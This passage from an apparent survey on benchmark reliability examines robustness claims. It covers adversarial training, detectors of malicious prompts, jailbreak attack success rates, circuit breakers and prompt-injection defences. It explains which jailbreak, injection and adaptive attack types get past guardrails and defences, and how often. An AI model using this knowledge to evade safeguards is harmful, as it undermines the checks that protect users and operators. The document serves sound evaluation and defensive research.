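Every algorithm beat plain training on at least one dataset, so eight papers could each have reported a win. Only two algorithms were ahead on average, and by no more than 0.2 points. Reporting only each algorithm's best dataset would inflate its advantage by about 1.6 points on average, which is small but larger than any algorithm's average advantage. Some of the wins may also be noise. MMD won by 2.1 points, for example, but its own score has a standard error of 1.4.

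An average can also hide differences between methods. On two of the datasets, all nine methods scored within half a point of each other, so those datasets hardly distinguish them. Leaving out those two datasets raises CORAL's lead only to 0.3 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt that all of the datasets reflect realistic uses. More averaging can't fix that problem, which the section on reporting covers.

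Benchmark selection was probably not the main reason the specialised algorithms had looked better in earlier papers. In this study, plain training beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on all four datasets where the paper makes that comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, stronger image processing and careful tuning made the difference, which suggests that earlier papers had compared new algorithms with weak baselines. They don't claim to have refuted those papers, and they allow that a specialised algorithm could still do better under other conditions.

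Tuning on the test domain could also give an algorithm a large lead over plain training. On a dataset of coloured digits, the algorithm IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0% when the researchers chose the settings using only data from the training domains. When they chose the settings using data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. Many earlier papers hadn't explained how the settings were chosen, so readers could not tell which data had been used.

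### Adversarial training, a claim that survived

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a claim about robustness that held up much better. Their method, adversarial training, looks for the most damaging allowed change to each training image and teaches the network to label the changed image correctly. In symbols, it looks for the network settings θ that minimise

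E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ in S

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and L the network's error. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, in this case any change that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount. A threat model specifies what an attacker can know and do. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under this threat model. They also published their code and invited others to break the networks.

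Later re-evaluations found most defences less robust than reported. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-tested nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and found seven vulnerable. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), six of the seven fell to a robust accuracy between 0% and 9%. Adversarial training kept 47% on CIFAR-10, in line with the original claim. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein ran a fixed set of attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, and 13 models lost more than 10%. Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

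The claim survived partly because it covered every change in S, whichever attack produced it, and the training worked towards that goal. Mądry and colleagues attacked sample images from as many as 100,000 random starting points and found nearly the same amount of damage each time. This suggested to them that other attacks of the same general type wouldn't find anything much worse. Most of the defences that failed had disrupted the gradients, which attackers use to find the most damaging change. This stopped the standard attacks but left the weaknesses in place for an attacker who could work around the disruption. The claim was also modest, since it allowed for attacks succeeding on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images.

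The protection doesn't extend far beyond the threat model. In *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020), a CIFAR-10 network trained by the same method had 63.5% accuracy against small changes, 36.7% when the attacker could change pixels twice as much, and 3.3% at five times as much. Some decline is a good sign, because an attacker with no limits should always succeed, and a defence that still seems to hold is probably just obstructing the particular attack used. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training raised the error on the artworks in ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 68.6%, and on ordinary photographs of the same objects from 7.9% to 25.1%.

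### What RobustBench changed

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attacks for testing it. A weak or badly tuned attack misses changes to an image that would have fooled the classifier, so it makes robust accuracy look too high. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard whose maintainers run the same four attacks on every model under a stated threat model. They also invite outsiders to try adaptive attacks, and they list the lowest accuracy anyone has found next to the standard result.

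The standard attacks can be too weak, so the software gives a warning when an attack that sees only the model's outputs does noticeably better than attacks that use its internals. This suggests that something is blocking the attacks that use internals, which are normally stronger. The pattern appeared with one model whose paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The standard attacks reduced this to 18.5%, and a simple adaptive attack reduced it to 7.4%.

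To keep its results reliable, the leaderboard excludes several types of defence, including those that make random choices, because no standard attack tests them well. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the ranking. The best entries in 2021 still used versions of adversarial training, and the top one had reached 66.6% on CIFAR-10.

RobustBench did less to address the choice of dataset. In 2021, 96 of its 127 entries were for CIFAR-10, 18 for the related CIFAR-100 and 13 for ImageNet. There is some evidence that the CIFAR-10 results carry over to similar images. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on other versions of the dataset, as long as the threat model stayed the same.

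The three large cross-dataset studies cover networks from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current classifiers would rank. However, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) still calls adversarial training the simplest way to measurably improve accuracy under attack. It also argues that because so many defences have been broken, reviewers demand near-perfect results from new ones, which discourages researchers from working on defences, while papers on attacks face looser checks.

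RobustBench remains the most widely used standard for this kind of robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). But it lists only robust models, so its users can't see how much ordinary accuracy they give up by choosing one. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary models for comparison. The newest robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models than the early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

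## Detectors of malicious prompts: near-perfect scores that fall on unseen datasets

Many chatbots and AI agents rely on a detector that checks each incoming prompt and blocks the ones that look malicious. Some detectors are guardrail models, separate classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Others are probes, small classifiers trained on the protected model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). Developers often report an AUC above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The test prompts usually come from the same datasets as the training prompts, and the AUC falls when the detector is tested on a dataset that wasn't used in training.

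### Why a test from the same sources is too easy

No single dataset covers every kind of attack, so developers combine many datasets. They may pool AdvBench with collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and add office emails and ordinary chatbot questions as harmless examples. Then they shuffle the prompts, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the pool into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

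The detector has never seen the test prompts, but it has seen thousands of others from the same datasets. When a dataset is all harmful or all harmless, the detector can label its prompts correctly by recognising the dataset, without learning anything about attacks. For example, if every email in the pool is harmless and every role-playing prompt is a jailbreak, a detector could pass the test by learning that emails are safe and role-play is dangerous. In use, it would let through an email containing a hidden malicious instruction and block a harmless fantasy game.

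A leave-one-dataset-out test removes this shortcut. Researchers train the detector on all the datasets except one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for every dataset:

resultᵢ = score on dataset i of a detector trained on every dataset except i

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did much the same with images when they held back one kind of picture at a time.

### Leaving out each dataset in turn

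In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to detectors of malicious prompts. The pool had 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It covered plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in emails, tables or other material the model reads. Fomin merged two of the password datasets, which left 17 for the test. Six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only harmless ones, and six contained both.

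The main detector was a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. It multiplied each activation by a learned weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a probability that the prompt was malicious. Its AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits that six of the datasets provide. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. At that level, the probe scores the harmless prompt above the malicious one in about one random pair in 11, compared with one in 250 in cross-validation. The AUC also fell for probes on three other models.

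| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with the dataset left out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUCs in the last row would give 16.9, not 16.5.) These four detectors would have looked practically equal in cross-validation, although two of them did much worse on unseen datasets.

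Part of the gap may come from pooling scores from 17 detectors, one for each left-out dataset, to calculate the AUC. Each detector was trained on slightly different data, so a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Pooling can therefore lower the AUC even if each detector ranks its own prompts well. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on comparing scores across detectors, also fell. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B when the detector flags every prompt with a score of at least 0.5. Accuracy is the share of attacks caught for an all-harmful dataset, and 100% minus the false-positive rate for an all-harmless one.

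| Dataset | Contents | Share harmful | Accuracy on a test split from the same source | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool results | 100% | – | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 100% | – | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 100% | – | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | – | 55.8% |
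| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 100% | – | 42.8% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | – | 63.1% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 91% | – | 78.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Injections | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
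| Dolly | Instructions | 0% | – | 99.6% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 0% | – | 98.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-writing examples | 0% | – | 95.1% |
| 10k Prompts | Mixed prompts | 0% | – | 92.4% |
| Enron | Office emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

On the six all-harmful datasets, the detector caught 73.2% of attacks on average. A paper that reported only InjecAgent would give 98.9%, a selection inflation of 26 points. The formula for the best of several results predicts about 27 points for six results with this much scatter, so InjecAgent's high score needs no special explanation. The section on reporting uses the same table to calculate a prediction interval for a new dataset.

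The type of attack doesn't predict the detector's accuracy well. The detector caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On indirect injections, its accuracy ranged from 98.9% on InjecAgent to 63.1% on BIPIA.

The ranking of the datasets by accuracy also changes with the model and with where the activations are read. With Qwen-3.5-2B, accuracy on InjecAgent was 0%. Even on Llama-3.1-8B, reading the activations at the end of the formatted prompt, a few tokens later than in the main test, raised accuracy on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%. A researcher who chose the position by checking only HarmBench would have made the detector much worse at finding injections in emails.

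### What the detector learned instead

The model's activations contained the information a detector would need to recognise the datasets and take the shortcut. Fomin trained another classifier to name the source of each prompt. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the detector, and 96.6% of the time using a second representation of the model's activations. Random guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time.

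A detector trained on some of the Enron emails wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. When Fomin left the whole archive out of training, the detector wrongly flagged 17% of the Enron emails. It may have learned the shortcut of associating emails with danger, because nearly all the emails left in the training pool, from LLMail and BIPIA, were attacks.

Datasets that are all harmful or all harmless can't explain the whole gap between cross-validation and the leave-one-dataset-out test, because the gap still averaged 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA. A dataset's harmful and harmless prompts may also differ in ways that have little to do with attacks, such as who wrote them or what template they follow, and a detector can learn those differences too.

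Fomin then tried seven ways to close the gap. The results below seem to be changes in average accuracy on the left-out datasets, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUC.

| Attempted fix | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Penalising the network for revealing the source dataset (DANN) | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
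| Weighting prompts inversely to the size of their dataset | −1.0 |
| The same, but with the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting features that depended on particular datasets (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

Deleting the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the drop on InjecAgent came from the particular directions removed. Fomin's explanation is that information about source and danger partly overlaps in the activations, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other.

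The results are consistent with shortcuts causing the gap but don't prove it. Fomin deleted 14 influential features that had each lost at least half their weight when some dataset was missing, and the AUC changed by only 0.1 points. Other features seem to have taken their place. The fixes also had only limited tuning, so a better-tuned version of one of them might still work.

### Limits of the leave-one-dataset-out result

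The workshop paper's only author, Fomin, chose the datasets and works at Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in how well existing safeguards perform. But Fomin released the code, and the main finding is unflattering to the paper's own detector.

When both had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe caught 20.5%, according to a table in the paper's appendix. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the probe beats Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections at the same false-positive rate. The probe was also compared with a language model asked to judge each prompt, but that model's performance depended heavily on its instructions. With one wording it caught 11% of indirect injections, and with another it caught 93% but also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

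A leave-one-dataset-out test can be too easy if a similar dataset stays in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. An audit found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets. All the duplicates were harmless prompts, but because of them the detector had sometimes trained on part of the held-out dataset. Both problems make the measured gap too small. But the test could understate accuracy for an operator who can train the detector on the kind of traffic it will face. The attacks were all static, so the results don't cover adaptive ones.

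### Ten guardrail models on 145 new prompts

The models in that study were mostly small, and the main detectors were probes built for the experiment. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten released guardrail models from developers including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. The test used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 points, so chance can't account for the fall.

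The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which was about 38% in the public set and 7% in the new one. A model that lets nearly everything through does well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy would fall on the new set even if it caught the same share of attacks. The last two columns below are estimates that correct for this by assuming each model handles harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

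| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The correction removes nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall. That model was about equally poor at catching harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's fall grows slightly, to about 61 points.

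Some of the new prompts may also have the wrong label. Young counted 135 of them as harmful, and two annotators' labels agreed closely. But the published samples include a safety question about household chemicals and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. Many people would want a guardrail model to allow both. Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. The 57.2 points therefore combine real misses with disagreements about what counts as harmful, and the paper doesn't give enough information to separate them.

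Young suspects some models may have trained on the public prompts, but says the results can't prove it. A difference in style between the two sets could produce the same fall.

Choosing guardrail models by how little their accuracy falls, as the paper recommends, seems mistaken. It would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which lost only 6.5 points because it started at 56.2%, and which wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B did about as well on the new prompts, within the margin of error, and 28.6 points better on the public ones.

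Stability under one kind of change didn't predict stability under another. When Young gave the models their instructions in seven different formats, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one point. Young takes this as a sign that the model understands harm rather than merely matching patterns, yet the same model's accuracy fell the most on new prompts. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the best detector changed across test settings. Larger neural networks usually performed best, but a simple word-based model was competitive on a set of difficult injections.

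### False alarms on harmless text

The falls in score described so far mostly concern missed attacks, but a detector can also fail on a new dataset by blocking harmless prompts, which a benchmark made only of attacks can't reveal. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, collected 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security, system instructions and the behaviour of AI models. They chose 872 by topic from public collections and used 600 that people had written to resemble attacks. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 and agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

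Shire and Kim measured ordinary performance with F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are really attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detector in one study, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on test prompts from its training sources and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of harmless ones written to resemble attacks.

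These prompts are a stress test, so the false-positive rate in normal use should be lower than 31%. If 2% of an operator's harmless traffic resembled the public security prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary test prompts, the detector would flag 1.8% of that harmless traffic. If half resembled the security prompts, as it might at a security company, the detector would flag about 16%.

A different threshold would not have solved the problem. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for three detectors, and none could keep its F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public security prompts. The lowest rate at that F1 was about 23%. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector confidently misclassified 32% of all the harmless security prompts, giving them scores of at least 0.9. A crude list of suspicious words and phrases caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks but flagged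 23% of these prompts, so security vocabulary alone seems to cause many of the false alarms.

Shire and Kim then expanded the training data with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the 600 written prompts, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. If they had tested the remedy only on prompts like the ones they added, they would have concluded that it worked.

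A single score can also hide opposite kinds of failure. One of the detectors caught only 44% of attacks phrased in the language of computer code and raised few false alarms. On legal text, it caught 99% of attacks but flagged about a quarter of harmless passages. An operator who saw only the average across subjects would not know which problem to expect.

### A perfect score and a zero

The largest reported fall is that of ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report that it had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on one test and 0.000 on another. They call this evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise to newer attacks. They work at Quickium Technology, which built GuardNet, a competing detector.

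The perfect score comes from 50 prompts that a language model generated for the company. With so few, a detector that misclassifies 5% of prompts would still get all 50 right about 8% of the time. The zero comes from JailbreakBench, where ProtectAI flagged none of the harmful requests.

The comparison also seems to treat the detectors unequally. The paper describes each F1 as the detector's best at any threshold. But on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. No detector's best F1 can be lower than that, so the reported F1 of zero must come from a narrower choice of thresholds. GuardNet's F1 on this test was 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

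ProtectAI's AUC on the same requests was 0.600, not much better than chance. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so ProtectAI could not separate the harmful requests from the benign ones well at any setting. This is a failure only if it was meant to separate them. The harmful requests in JailbreakBench are plain, with no attempt to override a system's instructions or disguise the goal. ProtectAI is a prompt-injection detector with two labels, "safe" and "injection". By that description, a plain request for help with a crime is harmful but is not an injection.

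Other tests support this reading. Fomin ran ProtectAI and several other released detectors on the pool of 17 datasets, and the detectors' results depended heavily on the kind of attack.

| Detector | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
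| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |

ProtectAI again caught no plain harmful requests, but it caught most jailbreaks. Shire and Kim found that it caught 86% of the injections in their ordinary test, with an AUC of 0.974. Many of those injections came from public datasets, which ProtectAI's developers may also have used, so the result doesn't prove that the detector generalises, but it does show that it can recognise far more than the 50 prompts in the company's test. The fall from 1.000 to 0.000 is therefore better evidence of the effect of changing the task than of memorisation.

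Llama Guard has the opposite profile. Meta built it to recognise harmful content, and it caught nearly all the plain harmful requests but only 27.4% of the indirect injections. A paper could make either detector look excellent or useless by choosing which column to report. Deepset's detector would look excellent in any of the first three columns because it flags almost everything.

ProtectAI's 8% on indirect injections is harder to excuse, since these are injections by any ordinary definition. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, taking into account what the detectors are meant to catch. Biswas left out BIPIA's hidden instructions to do something innocent, such as recommend a book, because a detector is "arguably right to score low" on them. (Fomin's figure may include some of them.) That left scams, misinformation and instructions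 that take over the model's output, for example by making it answer in code.

Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, and kept that threshold for the other tests. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. All three detectors let through instructions that took over the output. On average, they rated the attacks they missed as at most 1% likely to be malicious, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

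An operator who relied on ProtectAI alone would be exposed to both plain harmful requests and hidden instructions. Adding a detector built for harmful content, such as Llama Guard, would catch most of the plain requests, but it would help much less with the hidden instructions, most of which Llama Guard also misses.

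## Jailbreak and prompt-injection defences: the choice of attacks and tasks

Some defences, instead of detecting attacks, train the model to resist them or clean up the text it reads. Researchers usually sum up such a defence in one attack success rate, but the rate depends on the attack, the model under attack and the task the model was doing. A full account would give the rate for every combination of the three. A published robustness score is usually the result for one combination or an average over some of them.

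### Thirty attacks on ten models

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) filled in one such table. They had AI agents turn published jailbreak papers into working code, then ran 30 attacks on ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. Every test used AdvBench requests and the same judge.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 9.13%. Fifteen of the 30 attacks never succeeded against it. But one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%, and these two account for nearly half of the average. The other 28 had an average success rate of 5%.

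Suppose a research group had tested this model with only three of the 30 attacks, drawn at random. The chance that all three would come from the 15 that never succeeded is

(15/30) × (14/29) × (13/28) = 0.11

or 11%. About one such group in nine would report an attack success rate of zero. A group that chose its three attacks after seeing the results could always report zero, and would have 455 different sets to choose from. Testing more attacks helps slowly. With ten random attacks, the group would still have a 44% chance of missing both of the attacks that usually worked. It would need 23 of the 30 to bring that chance below 5%.

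The average over all 30 attacks describes the risk from attackers who each pick one attack at random. The 82% figure better describes the risk from an attacker who can try several attacks and keep the one that works.

The choice of attacks can also change which model looks safer. Attacks that revise the prompt in response to the model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time on GPT-4 and 26.8% on the much newer GPT-5.1. Attacks that generate many versions of a prompt and keep the best succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4 and 50.9% on GPT-5.1. A paper that used only the first type would therefore report a large improvement between the two models that the second type doesn't show.

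An attack success rate of 0% can also come from an attack that no longer works on anything. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks on six models. In three of the attacks, the attacker asks the model to play a fixed persona. All three had a success rate of 0% on GPT-4o, while the plain harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time. A defence tested on GPT-4o with only these three attacks would get a perfect score, the same as GPT-4o without the defence.

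### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a defence that works on the model's internal activations. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but an attack that gets past the refusal finds the ability to write the harmful answer intact. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt that ability. The training minimises

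c₁ × max(0, cos(h′, h)) on harmful answers + c₂ × ‖h′ − h‖ on harmless text

where h stands for the original model's activations and h′ for those of the model in training. The first term makes the activations behind a harmful answer as unrelated as possible to what they were, so that the model breaks off or produces nonsense. The second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. As training goes on, the weight shifts from the first term towards the second.

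The training targets harmful answers rather than any particular attack, so Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic". They claimed that it prevents harmful outputs even under powerful unseen attacks, with almost no loss of capability. The main test used HarmBench requests under ten conditions on two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and also included an adversarially trained version of Mistral. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

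| Type of attack | Mistral | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3 | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Evolved prompts | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Prompts transferred from another model | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
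| Rewriting by an attacker model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Optimised suffix | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Circuit breakers lowered the attack success rate in every row, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing a favourable attack, though its size varies widely between attacks. On Llama-3, the defence cut the success rate of evolved prompts by 3.7 percentage points and that of altered activations by 82.5 points.

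The comparison with adversarial training depends more on the choice of attack. The adversarially trained model had been trained against optimised suffixes, and in that row it did slightly better than circuit breakers. It did far worse against rewriting by an attacker model, which succeeded 59.9% of the time against it and 23.3% against circuit breakers. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, attribute this pattern to the attacks' different aims. Optimised suffixes push the model towards a fixed opening phrase, which the defence had learned to resist, while an attacker model relies much less on such a phrase. Readers who saw only the suffix row would have picked the weaker defence, but Zou and colleagues published all ten rows.

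Even with ten rows, the table includes no attack that builds up to a request over several turns of conversation, and Beyer and colleagues point to signs that models can become less robust in such conversations. Scores on the two capability benchmarks, MT-Bench and the Open LLM suite, hardly changed; Llama-3, for example, went from 8.05 to 8.00 on MT-Bench. But these benchmarks measure the quality of a model's answers, and a model could keep its scores on both while refusing many harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The usual test for that is XSTest, which Zou and colleagues had included in the training data as examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, so a good XSTest score would be weak evidence of how the model handles other harmless requests. According to Beyer and colleagues, most papers on defences report capability scores and skip tests of needless refusal,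 although earlier work, including a 2024 analysis of circuit breakers by Thompson and Sklar, had documented the trade-off between such refusals and robustness.

The claim of resistance to unseen attacks has fared worse than the table would suggest. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to twelve defences, circuit breakers among them, and exceeded a 90% success rate against most of the twelve, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. (The section on open-weight models covers circuit breakers when the attacker can change the model's weights.)

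### One injected instruction

In a prompt injection, the attacker's hidden instruction competes with the user's task, so a test's result depends on which instructions and tasks the evaluators choose.

StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Their developers reported success rates near zero for simple attacks. Attacks that use an algorithm to optimise the injected text succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign. But Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that these figures came mainly from tests with a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase.

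Jia and colleagues downloaded the released models and tested them with many instructions on two benchmarks. One combined seven language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, into 4,900 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The other had 1,000 pairs of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the models' scores on the attacker's task, as a percentage of the full score, first for the language tasks and then for the multiple-choice questions.

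| Model | Simple attack | Optimised attack | Optimised attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 52, 46 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| With StruQ | 3, 10 | 80, 88 | 100, 100 |
| With SecAlign | 6, 14 | 24, 72 | 46, 88 |

The original claims roughly held against the simple attack. Some of the remaining 10% and 14% may not be successful attacks, since a model that gets the user's multiple-choice question wrong can give the attacker's answer by chance. The optimised attacks account for most of the difference. They take a lot of computation, so Jia and colleagues used only 50 pairs of language tasks and 25 pairs of questions. SecAlign's 72% is 18 cases out of 25, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 51% and 88%, which is still far above the 0% in the original paper.

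The claim that the defences keep the model useful also depended on which model was used for comparison. The developers had a judge compare answers from the defended and undefended models with answers from an older OpenAI model, and both won about equally often. Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with undefended Llama-3. StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the comparisons and SecAlign's 36.4%, where equal quality would give about 50%. Scores on the seven language tasks fell from 65% to 54% with StruQ and to 48% with SecAlign. Comparison with a weak enough opponent can hide such damage, because a good model and a damaged one can both win most of the time.

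A third defence, Instruction Hierarchy, trains a model to prioritise a developer's instructions over outside text. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. The defence did not make the model less useful, but the simple attack still scored 68% on the language tasks and 75% on the questions. The paper that introduced the defence reported that it worked but did not specify the injected instructions used to test it.

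Jia and colleagues also tested two detectors. One of them, Attention Tracker, checks for signs that the model's attention has moved from the user's instruction to an injected one. Its AUC on the multiple-choice questions was a perfect 1.00, but it still missed 69% of the attacks because its alarm threshold was wrong for this benchmark.

### Eight defences on nineteen benchmarks

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on 13 task sets of its own and on six existing benchmarks. Four of the six test AI agents, and the other two, OpenPromptInjection and SEP, use ordinary text tasks. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on the six existing benchmarks.

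| Defence | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP | OpenPromptInjection | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 42 | 40 | 37 | 44 | 72 |
| PISanitizer | 3 | 7 | 7 | 38 | 4 | 3 |
| SecAlign++ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| DataFilter | 0 | 8 | 3 | 27 | 7 | 1 |
| PromptArmor | 5 | 6 | 1 | 37 | 31 | 69 |
| DataSentinel | 2 | 32 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 29 |
| PromptGuard | 0 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
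| Attention Tracker | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every defence brought the attack success rate down to 3% or lower on at least one benchmark. PromptArmor's lowest rate is 1% and its average is 25%, so reporting only its best result would understate the average by 24 points. PromptArmor made no difference on WASP, which tests agents that read web pages. DataSentinel stopped every attack on OpenPromptInjection and almost none on AgentDyn.

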